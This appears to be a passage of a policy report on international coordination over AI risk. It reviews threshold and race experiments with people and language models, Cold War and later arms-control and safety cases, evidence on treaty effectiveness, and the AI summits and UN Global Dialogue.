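*Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether groups could prevent a disaster without knowing exactly how much they had to contribute. Ten players each held 20 chips, of which half cost €0.10 to contribute and half cost €1. Every contributed chip returned €0.05 to each player. If the group's total fell below a threshold, disaster struck and each player lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged their own share, but neither was binding. When players knew that the threshold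 was 150 chips, most groups reached it. When it could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, groups still set ambitious targets and made pledges, but then contributed far less and failed to prevent the disaster. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did little harm when the threshold was known.

The payoffs explain the collapse. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and each player is due to give 15 chips. A player who holds back the last five saves less than €5 and loses €15, so anyone who expects the others to contribute has good reason to contribute too. When the threshold is uncertain and contributions are within its possible range, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player who gives it, who also gets €0.05 back. A chip that costs €1 therefore returns €0.20 to the giver, although it is worth €2 to the ten players together,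 so they are in a prisoner's dilemma again. The pledges were probably less dishonest than they look, because a player loses nothing by endorsing a target that would benefit everyone.

By the same arithmetic, the range would have to shrink from 100 chips to fewer than 16 before a player would gain by giving the last €1 chip. In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found a dividing line of this kind. Groups often avoided the disaster when the uncertainty was small and almost never did when it was large.

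Nobody knows which capability or skipped test would make an AI system catastrophic, so AI negotiators are closer to the players with the uncertain threshold. Joint research could in principle help by showing where the danger begins. The experiments suggest that learning a little more about this might not change anyone's behavior, and that agreement on a general goal, such as avoiding catastrophic risk, is weak evidence of what the signatories will do to achieve it.

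### A race between volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has the design closest to the race models. The researchers recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

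Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only a player who won or tied could suffer one. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment, and applied to a player who was unsafe in every round, while a player who was unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a third of it. The payoffs below are expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules. The last column shows what volunteers did from the second round on.

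| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe move against an always-safe rival | Unsafe choices by volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, players lost nothing overall when both rushed. At 60% and 90%, rushing together was ruinous, yet volunteers still chose to rush more often than not. One possible reason, shown in the fourth column, is that a single unsafe move was enough to beat a consistently safe rival, and even in the riskiest treatment that move carried only a 10% chance of a setback.

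The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected players to make safer choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rates were practically identical. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe choices, and it did not. They added the 10% treatment later. In a simple comparison, players in that treatment made unsafe choices significantly more often, but 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment and 43% in the 90% treatment. Regressions that controlled for nationality, age and sex showed no significant effect of the maximum risk.

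The effect in the title comes from analyses the researchers devised after seeing these failures. Among players who had just made a safe move against a safe rival, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind were more likely to rush. This effect was only just significant in one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Falling behind may well encourage haste, but this evidence is weaker than the title implies.

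The rival's last move was a better predictor. For a player who had just been safe and was in an average position, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 or 1.9 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. This association was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in a separate analysis that allowed each pair its own starting tendency to play unsafely, so it may partly reflect that some pairs were more reckless than others from the beginning.

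The three treatments differed only in the maximum risk. None let players send messages, and the instructions describe no stage for talking, so the experiment cannot show whether communication slows a race. Monitoring was almost perfect, since each player saw the other's move, progress and accumulated risk after every round. But players had no way to agree on restraint beforehand, and more than half their choices were unsafe. The researchers name commitment, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns among the things to test next. Running the same race with a chat window would also be cheap and useful.

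### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%. The human average was 56%. A model whose average was close to the human one did not necessarily play like a person. People varied widely and responded mainly to what their rival had just done, whereas most models kept to a narrow range of behaviour, and some responded more to the stated risk or to their position in the race.

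Pham and colleagues also tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly in 97% of answers but updated the state of the race correctly in only 22%. In a separate trial, they replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters, and swapping the letters changed how the models' choices varied with the story around the game. They did not report this comprehension test for the seven models they compared with people, so it is unclear how far those models' choices reflect reasoning about the race.

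The human and machine results are also a reason not to rely too heavily on simulated populations. At its main setting, the evolutionary model predicts unsafe play in 99% of moves at the lowest maximum risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. Volunteers behaved almost the same at the middle and highest levels. The model came closer to the human data only after the researchers assumed that strategies spread almost regardless of their payoffs.

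The models in that race couldn't exchange messages either. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, added messages to four simpler games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Pairs of small language models played ten rounds, and in half the games each model sent one non-binding sentence before every move. The main measure was how often a model changed its action from one round to the next. Messages cut the average rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. A model that cheats every round never changes its action, so this drop alone doesn't show more cooperation, but mutual cooperation also rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

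Much of the headline result comes from two models, Qwen and Granite. Without messages, they changed their action more than 90% of the time, mostly by alternating mechanically, and they stopped doing this when messages were added. Messages reduced switching by only 14.5 points for Gemma and 8.3 points for Falcon, and they made behaviour significantly less steady in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and story. When Lorè and colleagues replaced the partner's message with irrelevant text, Falcon's expected switching fell by about as much as it did with the real message. Some of the effect therefore came from the extra words in the prompt rather than from what the partner said.

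This is useful evidence about software agents that may one day bargain with each other, though the models in the messaging study had only seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than leading systems. It is not evidence about governments, because a language model in these games has no voters, domestic rivals or memory of past betrayals, and its choices partly reflect how people in its training text have talked about cooperation.

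### From volunteers to governments

Experiments with human participants are better evidence, but they too leave out much of what makes international coordination difficult. Volunteers in the AI race experiment could earn a bonus of at most £5. A company deciding whether to delay a model may have billions at stake, and a government may believe that its security depends on the outcome. People who keep their word in a laboratory, where they have little to lose by doing so, might not keep it when the stakes are that high.

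Volunteers also decide for themselves, while states and companies decide through committees, ministries and boards. In *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that groups treat one another more competitively than individuals do. A player in a resource game usually has to persuade only the people in the room, but a negotiator who reaches an understanding abroad still has to defend it to colleagues who were not there.

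Governments have some advantages over the volunteers in experiments. Most volunteers play anonymous strangers they will never meet again, while officials deal with the same countries for decades and can build a reputation. Officials can also bring in technical experts, add inspections and trade a concession on AI for one on something else. Laboratory effects therefore aren't necessarily too optimistic. The direction of the effect (discussion makes cooperation more likely) is more likely to apply to governments than its size.

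The clearest gap between these experiments and AI coordination is that players learn the exact results of each round, often within seconds, whereas a government may never learn how thoroughly a foreign developer tested its model. In the experiments with uncertain thresholds, players didn't know exactly where the threshold lay, but they could still count one another's chips afterwards. Future experiments would be considerably more relevant to AI if players received noisy information about their rivals' conduct.

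### Tabletop exercises

Tabletop exercises, by contrast, give up experimental control to put participants in a detailed imaginary crisis and let them act in almost any way they can think of. The best-known AI example is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and leading AI companies over several years of imagined progress. The teams choose research and policies and negotiate openly or in secret, and facilitators tell them the results of their choices.

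*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. In these games, AI races tended to destabilise the imagined world. Teams often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity mattered repeatedly, because a lead is worth less if a rival can steal it. Sudden crises could also change the course of a game.

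These patterns are plausible, and several match the models and experiments. But the game's designers already believed that races were dangerous and cooperation was valuable, and they wrote rules under which both proved true. The facilitators who described the patterns had also decided what happened in the game. Participants knew that they were in an exercise about AI risk, and a team that signs an agreement near the end of a workshop never has to carry it out.

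Simulation exercises are good at exposing problems that a simple game leaves out, such as two teams signing an agreement without settling who may declare it broken. To measure the effect of continuous contact, organisers would have to run the same scenario many times and randomly choose which games include a standing channel between the rival teams. They would also have to set in advance how each choice affects the risk, and use scorers who did not know which games had the channel.

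## What earlier dangerous technologies show

Rival governments and competing companies have used regular talks to manage dangerous technologies for more than sixty years. None of the six cases here was a controlled experiment, so each outcome has at least one possible explanation other than the talks, and in some cases that explanation is better.

### Warships at close quarters

In the 1960s American and Soviet forces harassed each other at sea almost routinely, flying low over ships, bumping hulls and rehearsing attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes at an American aircraft carrier, killing everyone on board, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012). The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

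The agreement bans simulated attacks, aerobatics over the other side's ships and shining lights at a ship's bridge. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides must also give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, send complaints through the naval attachés in each capital, and meet yearly to review how the agreement is working. It doesn't limit the size or weapons of either fleet. The agreement is formally binding but has no penalties, so it depends heavily on contact between officers.

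At the first review, in 1973, the head of the American delegation told his team not to boast or hunt for secrets, and to accept that the Russians might be right, as Winkler (2016) recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie*. Ten years later, Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that when the Americans used a review to raise a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

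The reviews continued even when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States complained of six violations in eight days during a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea, and two more incidents followed. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how senior officers considered postponing the May review. A legal adviser objected that the review was the proper place to seek redress, and the delegation flew to Moscow, though it declined the usual lavish hospitality.

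Incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, according to figures Pedrozo takes from another author. Relations were already improving and the collisions had frightened both sides, which could explain some of the drop. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, describes the agreement's first years as benign and says American policy brought the fleets into closer contact in the 1980s. That made the 1980s a harder test, but the fleets mostly continued to behave correctly. The worst exception came in February 1988, when two Soviet warships rammed two American ones in the Black Sea.

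One episode is more persuasive than the yearly totals. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the Soviet Navy obstructed the American and Japanese recovery operation. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure and, as the American fleet commander remembered it, the Soviets stopped. A change soon after a complaint is stronger evidence than two events in the same decade. However, this account rests on the memories of American officers, collected by a historian sympathetic to the agreement.

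The agreement also had limits. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* notes that it left out encounters between submarines at American insistence. Lacy (1991), in *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building*, thought that such naval measures were usually either manageable but marginal or unacceptable to one side. Regular reviews also didn't prevent a later decline in behaviour. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported that the two navies reaffirmed the agreement in a year of several aggressive Russian encounters. Moss, in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, describes more close passes in 2017 and traces part of the difficulty to Moscow's request for fixed minimum distances, which Washington refused and the 1972 negotiators never settled.

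A 1998 US–China maritime agreement is the closest thing to a comparison group. It copied the yearly consultations but left out the special signals that American and Soviet ships used, according to another U.S. Naval Institute article. Serious incidents continued. A Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, and in 2009 Chinese vessels forced an American surveillance ship to make an emergency stop. Pedrozo, who was arguing against a new agreement, offers two reasons why the Soviet model would not transfer. China and the United States disagree about whether military surveillance is lawful in the waters off China's coast, and between 2005 and 2009 most of the harassment came from civilian agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. Yearly meetings worked better between parties that agreed on what counted as a violation and commanded the ships involved.

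### Crisis hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. It was a teleprinter rather than a telephone because written messages are easier to translate accurately. Operators at both ends test the link around the clock.

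The hotline between Washington and Moscow was first put to serious use in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the area. It is impossible to know whether the message prevented a clash, because both governments wanted to stay out of the war and might have held back anyway. A hotline can also carry false messages. When Jimmy Carter used it to protest about Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops.

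The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. After the collision in 2001, American officials spent hours trying to get their Chinese counterparts to take a call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with China's defence minister, and Beijing refused.

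Both of these silences are harder to fix than a technical failure. Chinese officers may have lacked authority to speak before their leaders had settled on a position. In 2023 Beijing refused to talk as a form of protest, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Some Chinese analysts also argue that crisis lines make American patrols near China safer and therefore more frequent. The Moscow line did not face these problems, because after the Cuban missile crisis both leaders believed they might need it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking, and that without one the AI incident channel planned in 2026 could also go unanswered.

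### Scientists without authority

Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. The Pugwash Conferences that grew out of this meeting became the best-known unofficial dialogue of the Cold War. Participants spoke for themselves, although Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend. Conferences took place almost every year, with smaller meetings in between.

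The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders. Supporters say the conferences contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground and the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles.

The claim about missile defence is the stronger one. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that such defences would drive each side to build more missiles to overwhelm them. Many Soviet officials found it absurd to call a defence dangerous. Premier Alexei Kosygin angrily rejected the idea when Johnson and his defence secretary put it to him in June 1967, yet five years later his government signed the treaty. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) describes how Soviet scientists heard the argument from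 American colleagues and took it to their own officials.

Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their minds. The United States had begun to build its own defences, which gave them a reason to bargain, and the Soviet system around Moscow was costly and of doubtful use. The scientists who attended the conferences probably already favoured arms control, so their later support for it doesn't show that the conferences persuaded them.

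The Cuban missile crisis and public alarm over radioactive fallout explain the test ban at least as well as Pugwash's influence does. Pugwash scientists had proposed sealed automatic seismic stations to detect underground explosions. Governments took up the proposal but could not agree on how many inspections should accompany the stations, so the treaty did not ban underground tests. Pugwash seems to have supplied ideas that officials could use once they wanted an agreement, but it had no way to make them want one.

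### A pledge to stop stealing trade secrets

American companies had complained for years that Chinese government hackers stole their designs and passed them to Chinese competitors. On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property for economic advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. Senior officials began meeting about every six months to discuss cybercrime, and they set up a hotline for it.

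Nine months later, *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, examined whether anything had changed. It counted 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye believed to be based in China or to serve Chinese state interests. Of the break-ins, 182 were on American networks. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gave the count as more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% in two years and reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

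FireEye gave the pledge little credit, because the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. It offered three other causes. Xi was reorganising the military's hacking units and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends. Public reports, including FireEye's own in 2013, had exposed a Chinese military unit. The United States had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014 and was openly preparing sanctions in the weeks before the summit.

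The summit may have had some effect, though. The count fell by about two a month between April 2014 and July 2015. At that pace it would have been around 20 in May 2016, but it was under five. The threat of sanctions and the pledge came within weeks of each other, so their effects can't be separated in monthly figures. FireEye also suspected that some of the drop before Xi's visit was meant to avoid embarrassment during it.

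The counts also have weaknesses. Victims often discover a break-in months after it starts, so a report published in June 2016 probably missed some from that spring. FireEye mainly saw its own customers' networks, and groups that became stealthier would look as if they had stopped. Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. Several went after technology with both commercial and military uses, such as navigation software, which made it hard to tell whether a theft broke the promise. Some of the hacking may have moved elsewhere. A Kaspersky researcher quoted by NDTV saw a surge of activity against Russia, India, Japan and South Korea from late 2015.

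FireEye had no commercial reason to exaggerate the decline in Chinese hacking. The International Business Times article *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reported that the company cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million.

The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign against companies that run other firms' computer networks. By then the regular cyber meetings had lapsed and the two countries were in a trade war. China faced tariffs whether or not it hacked American companies, so it had less to lose by resuming. Some of the apparent resurgence may only reflect investigators catching up with groups that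 had reorganised and become better at hiding. The pledge probably helped while sanctions were a real threat and the relationship seemed worth protecting.

### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Members hold review conferences, and since 1987 they have exchanged yearly declarations about laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

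The Soviet Union helped write the convention while expanding its weapons programme. In the 1970s it built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as civilian laboratories, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented that explanation to scientists in the United States, some of whom found it plausible. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, which Matthew Meselson and his colleagues did not publish until 1994, showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site on the same day.

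Western governments took about fourteen years to learn the scale of the programme, and they did so because a Soviet institute director defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. The convention's meetings and declarations contributed very little to its detection, and friendly contact between scientists even helped the Soviet government spread its cover story.

Richard Nixon ordered the United States to give up biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. American officials doubted that such weapons were militarily useful and did not want poorer countries to copy them. The convention may still have discouraged other states from starting programmes, and it gave Britain and the United States grounds to demand answers from Moscow. The Soviet programme was older than the convention and might have grown without it, so it is unfair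 to blame the talks for the programme. Members later spent years negotiating over inspections, until the United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001.

### Nuclear operators reviewing one another

After the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies visits each plant, watches the staff at work and writes a confidential report. INPO also grades each plant and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives when they meet. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the system *Hostages of Each Other* because one company's accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country.

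American reactors ran at 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, and emergency shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. But government regulators tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, which could account for some of the improvement. Financial incentives also mattered, and Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) associated the sale and merger of plants in newly competitive electricity markets with a 10% improvement in operating performance.

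Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how regulation made peer review effective. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987 the government regulator found operators asleep on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then told the company's directors bluntly that senior managers were at fault, and the top executives left.

Operators took the method abroad in May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. Nearly every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it, including companies in rival states. No world regulator backs WANO, and it keeps its reports confidential, so outsiders have much less evidence of its effect. The owner of the Fukushima reactors was a member when a tsunami wrecked them in 2011. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how staff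 ran plants rather than on whether a plant's design could withstand a large wave. After the accident, members agreed to broader and more frequent reviews.

### What treaties achieve on average

Historians tend to write about agreements that succeeded or failed dramatically, so their cases are a poor guide to what usually happens. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) looked for every quantitative evaluation of a treaty. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, his team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases, found 224 evaluations, and pooled the 82 stronger ones in a statistical analysis. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, and treaties in other fields mostly did not.

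Of the design choices the researchers examined, only enforcement showed promise, so Poirier and Hoffman recommend it to policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The finding covers maritime and security treaties, the fields nearest to AI risk. But governments may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are.

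The same analysis also offers some support for talks. Where treaties worked, they seemed to do so by socialising officials into shared norms rather than through slower legal processes, and regular meetings are one of the main ways officials influence one another. This supports AI forums only indirectly, because the study covers treaties and most of what AI forums produce is voluntary.

Selection bias can make a useless pledge look effective, because members may already differ from outsiders. Suppose that a hundred developers include 40 careful ones, each with a 5% chance of a serious accident in a year, and 60 hasty ones, each with a 20% chance. Thirty careful developers and ten hasty ones sign a forum's safety pledge, which has no effect. The average chance of an accident is still 8.75% among signers and 17.5% among the rest.

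| | Careful | Hasty | Expected accidents | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 30 | 10 | 3.5 | 8.75% |
| Did not sign | 10 | 50 | 10.5 | 17.5% |

The signatories have exactly half the accident rate of the others, although the pledge did nothing. A researcher could see this by comparing careful signatories with careful non-signatories, but in practice nobody can reliably tell who is careful. The bias can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. Rival navies, for example, negotiate about collisions because they have had many, so their treaty may look useless compared with the peaceful record of two navies that never needed one.

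The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that formally promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments mostly kept that promise. Jana von Stein reanalysed the evidence in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) and concluded that much of the difference between these governments and those that didn't sign existed beforehand, because the governments that made the promise were already the most likely to keep it.

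Studies of international organisations and conflict face the same difficulty. In *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (2004), Charles Boehmer, Erik Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom studied military disputes between pairs of countries. They distinguished organisations that mainly host meetings, those that can carry out decisions, and those that can mediate or enforce. Organisations with a security mandate and a highly developed structure were associated with fewer disputes, and most others made little difference. On this evidence, adding another annual meeting would do less than giving an existing body staff and a definite job. The result is a correlation, however, and countries that trust each other may find it easier to build strong organisations.

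### Easy promises

States keep most of their treaty promises, even when nobody punishes them for breaking one. Some scholars concluded in the early 1990s that penalties hardly matter, and that breaches come mostly from vague wording or a lack of means to comply. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom disagreed in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that compliance is high largely because governments promise little more than they would have done anyway. They defined the depth of cooperation as the difference between what a treaty requires and what a state would do without it. States gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so it needs stronger enforcement.

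Developers can comply fully with an agreement because it asks little of them, as an invented example shows. Suppose that two developers agree to delay their next models by *d* weeks. A developer that cheats gains *d*² because its lead compounds, and loses 3*d* because its rival will not cooperate again. A two-week delay needs no penalty, since cheating gains 4 and loses 6. With a four-week delay, cheating gains 16 and loses 12, so the developers would need a penalty of at least 4. A six-week delay would need a penalty of at least 18. If nobody can impose penalties, the developers will agree on three weeks or less and comply fully. An auditor who measured only compliance would miss that the lack of penalties had kept the delay short.

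This argument is a strong reason to distrust a high rate of kept promises, but a weaker reason to dismiss promises that are easy to keep. The Incidents at Sea Agreement required little of either navy, since neither gained much from near-collisions, but behaviour apparently changed because, as in a stag hunt, each side could now expect the other to stop as well. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's objection applies most strongly when a party would gain by breaking an agreement that its partner keeps, as the Soviet military believed it would with biological weapons.

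### What the better cases had in common

In the two most encouraging cases, people with practical knowledge could see violations directly. A destroyer's crew knows at once when an aircraft flies over its deck, and a visiting engineer can watch a control room. FireEye's counts were less complete, but they let outsiders measure Chinese conduct without relying on the Chinese government's own claims. The biological weapons convention had no comparable source of evidence until a defector came forward.

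The contact in those two cases was also regular and narrowly focused, with officers reviewing particular encounters and engineers reviewing particular plants. Pugwash covered a much wider range of subjects, which may have helped ideas spread but makes its effects hard to trace. Violations could also be punished, since either navy could harass the other in return and American reactor companies faced a regulator and an insurer. Chinese hacking resumed after the threat of sanctions was no longer tied to hacking.

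AI is a harder case in several ways. A navy can order its captains to keep their distance, but governments do not have that kind of authority over the private companies that develop most advanced AI. An understanding between two governments may also fail to reach the people causing the trouble, as with the Chinese fishing boats and cargo ships that harassed American vessels. FireEye likewise doubted that the 72 hacking groups it tracked all took the same direction from Beijing.

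Nuclear operators are a closer match for private AI developers, but most American electricity companies in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping one another run reactors safely. AI developers compete for the same customers. Each may depend on the others' safety if a disaster would lead to regulation of them all, but it could also gain business from a rival's smaller failures.

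The pace of AI development is a further difficulty. The naval agreement took four years from the American proposal for talks to signing, and the warships it covered then served for decades. AI developers can release several models in a year, so an annual review may discuss systems they have already replaced. Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025), in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, warn that global governance is costly and slow, and that AI's pace makes it hard to design rules that keep up. They draw on two decades of diplomacy over cyberattacks, which they found produced slow results and weak enforcement.

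Software is also difficult to count. A satellite can photograph a shipyard, but a copy of an AI model fits on storage devices that a person can carry. In this respect AI is closer to hacking tools and biological research, where unverified promises have a poor record. Some parts of AI are easier to observe. The largest data centres are big buildings that use a lot of power, and Rice and Lindsey Curtet argue that recent work by security researchers shows that hostile use of AI can be tracked. Counting attacks, as FireEye did, may therefore be easier than finding out how carefully a foreign laboratory tested an unreleased model.

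## What government forums have produced

Governments that meet about AI have produced mostly text since 2023. They rarely have anything to discuss as specific as the ships and dates that naval officers could argue about at their yearly meetings on near-collisions.

### The AI summits

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Who stayed out | Place of safety on the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No government that attended | The whole agenda |
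| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China | One of three themes |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, United Kingdom | One of five themes, under the name "trust" |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations at first, more later | No leading AI power | Part of one of seven pillars |
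| Geneva, June 2027 | – | – | One of two priorities |

At Bletchley, governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. A smaller group, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models before and after release.

In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI was one of the 16, although the Chinese government signed neither of the summit's official texts.

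The two governments that refused to sign the Paris statement, Britain and the United States, had nearly opposite complaints. Britain thought the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and neglected national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against heavy regulation and told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

Both governments signed the New Delhi summit's declaration a year later. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations signed on the day, and that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. The count later rose to 89 countries and the EU, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). ThePrint (2026) lists Russia,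 China and the United States among the signatories. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, had told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Washington still endorsed the declaration, which was easy to do because it required nothing of the United States.

*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes New Delhi as the point where the summits turned from AI's hazards to spreading its benefits. The agendas suggest that this turn began earlier, in Seoul, and went further in Paris, although counting themes is a crude measure because one theme can get more attention than another. One possible cause is that later hosts invited many more countries, and countries without frontier developers tend to care more about access to AI than about how developers test it. Another is the change of government in the United States three weeks before Paris. Four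 summits are too few to separate the two explanations.

The summits are also getting further apart. Seoul came less than seven months after Bletchley, Paris about nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. The next summit, 16 months after New Delhi, will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

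Switzerland wants Geneva to establish stable processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). These would fill a gap, because each host has chosen its own agenda and no permanent secretariat checks at each summit how governments and companies followed up on the last one.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Dialogue is open to every member state, and companies, academics and civil society also take part. It meets for up to two days a year alongside another UN conference. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* lists among its subjects safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity between countries, human rights, open-source development and ways to make national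 rules work together. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that military AI is outside the Dialogue's mandate and that UN officials present it as a complement to other forums rather than a replacement.

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. If each delegation had spoken for five minutes, the speeches would have taken more than 13 hours. Governments can show what they care about at a meeting of that size, but they have little time to negotiate.

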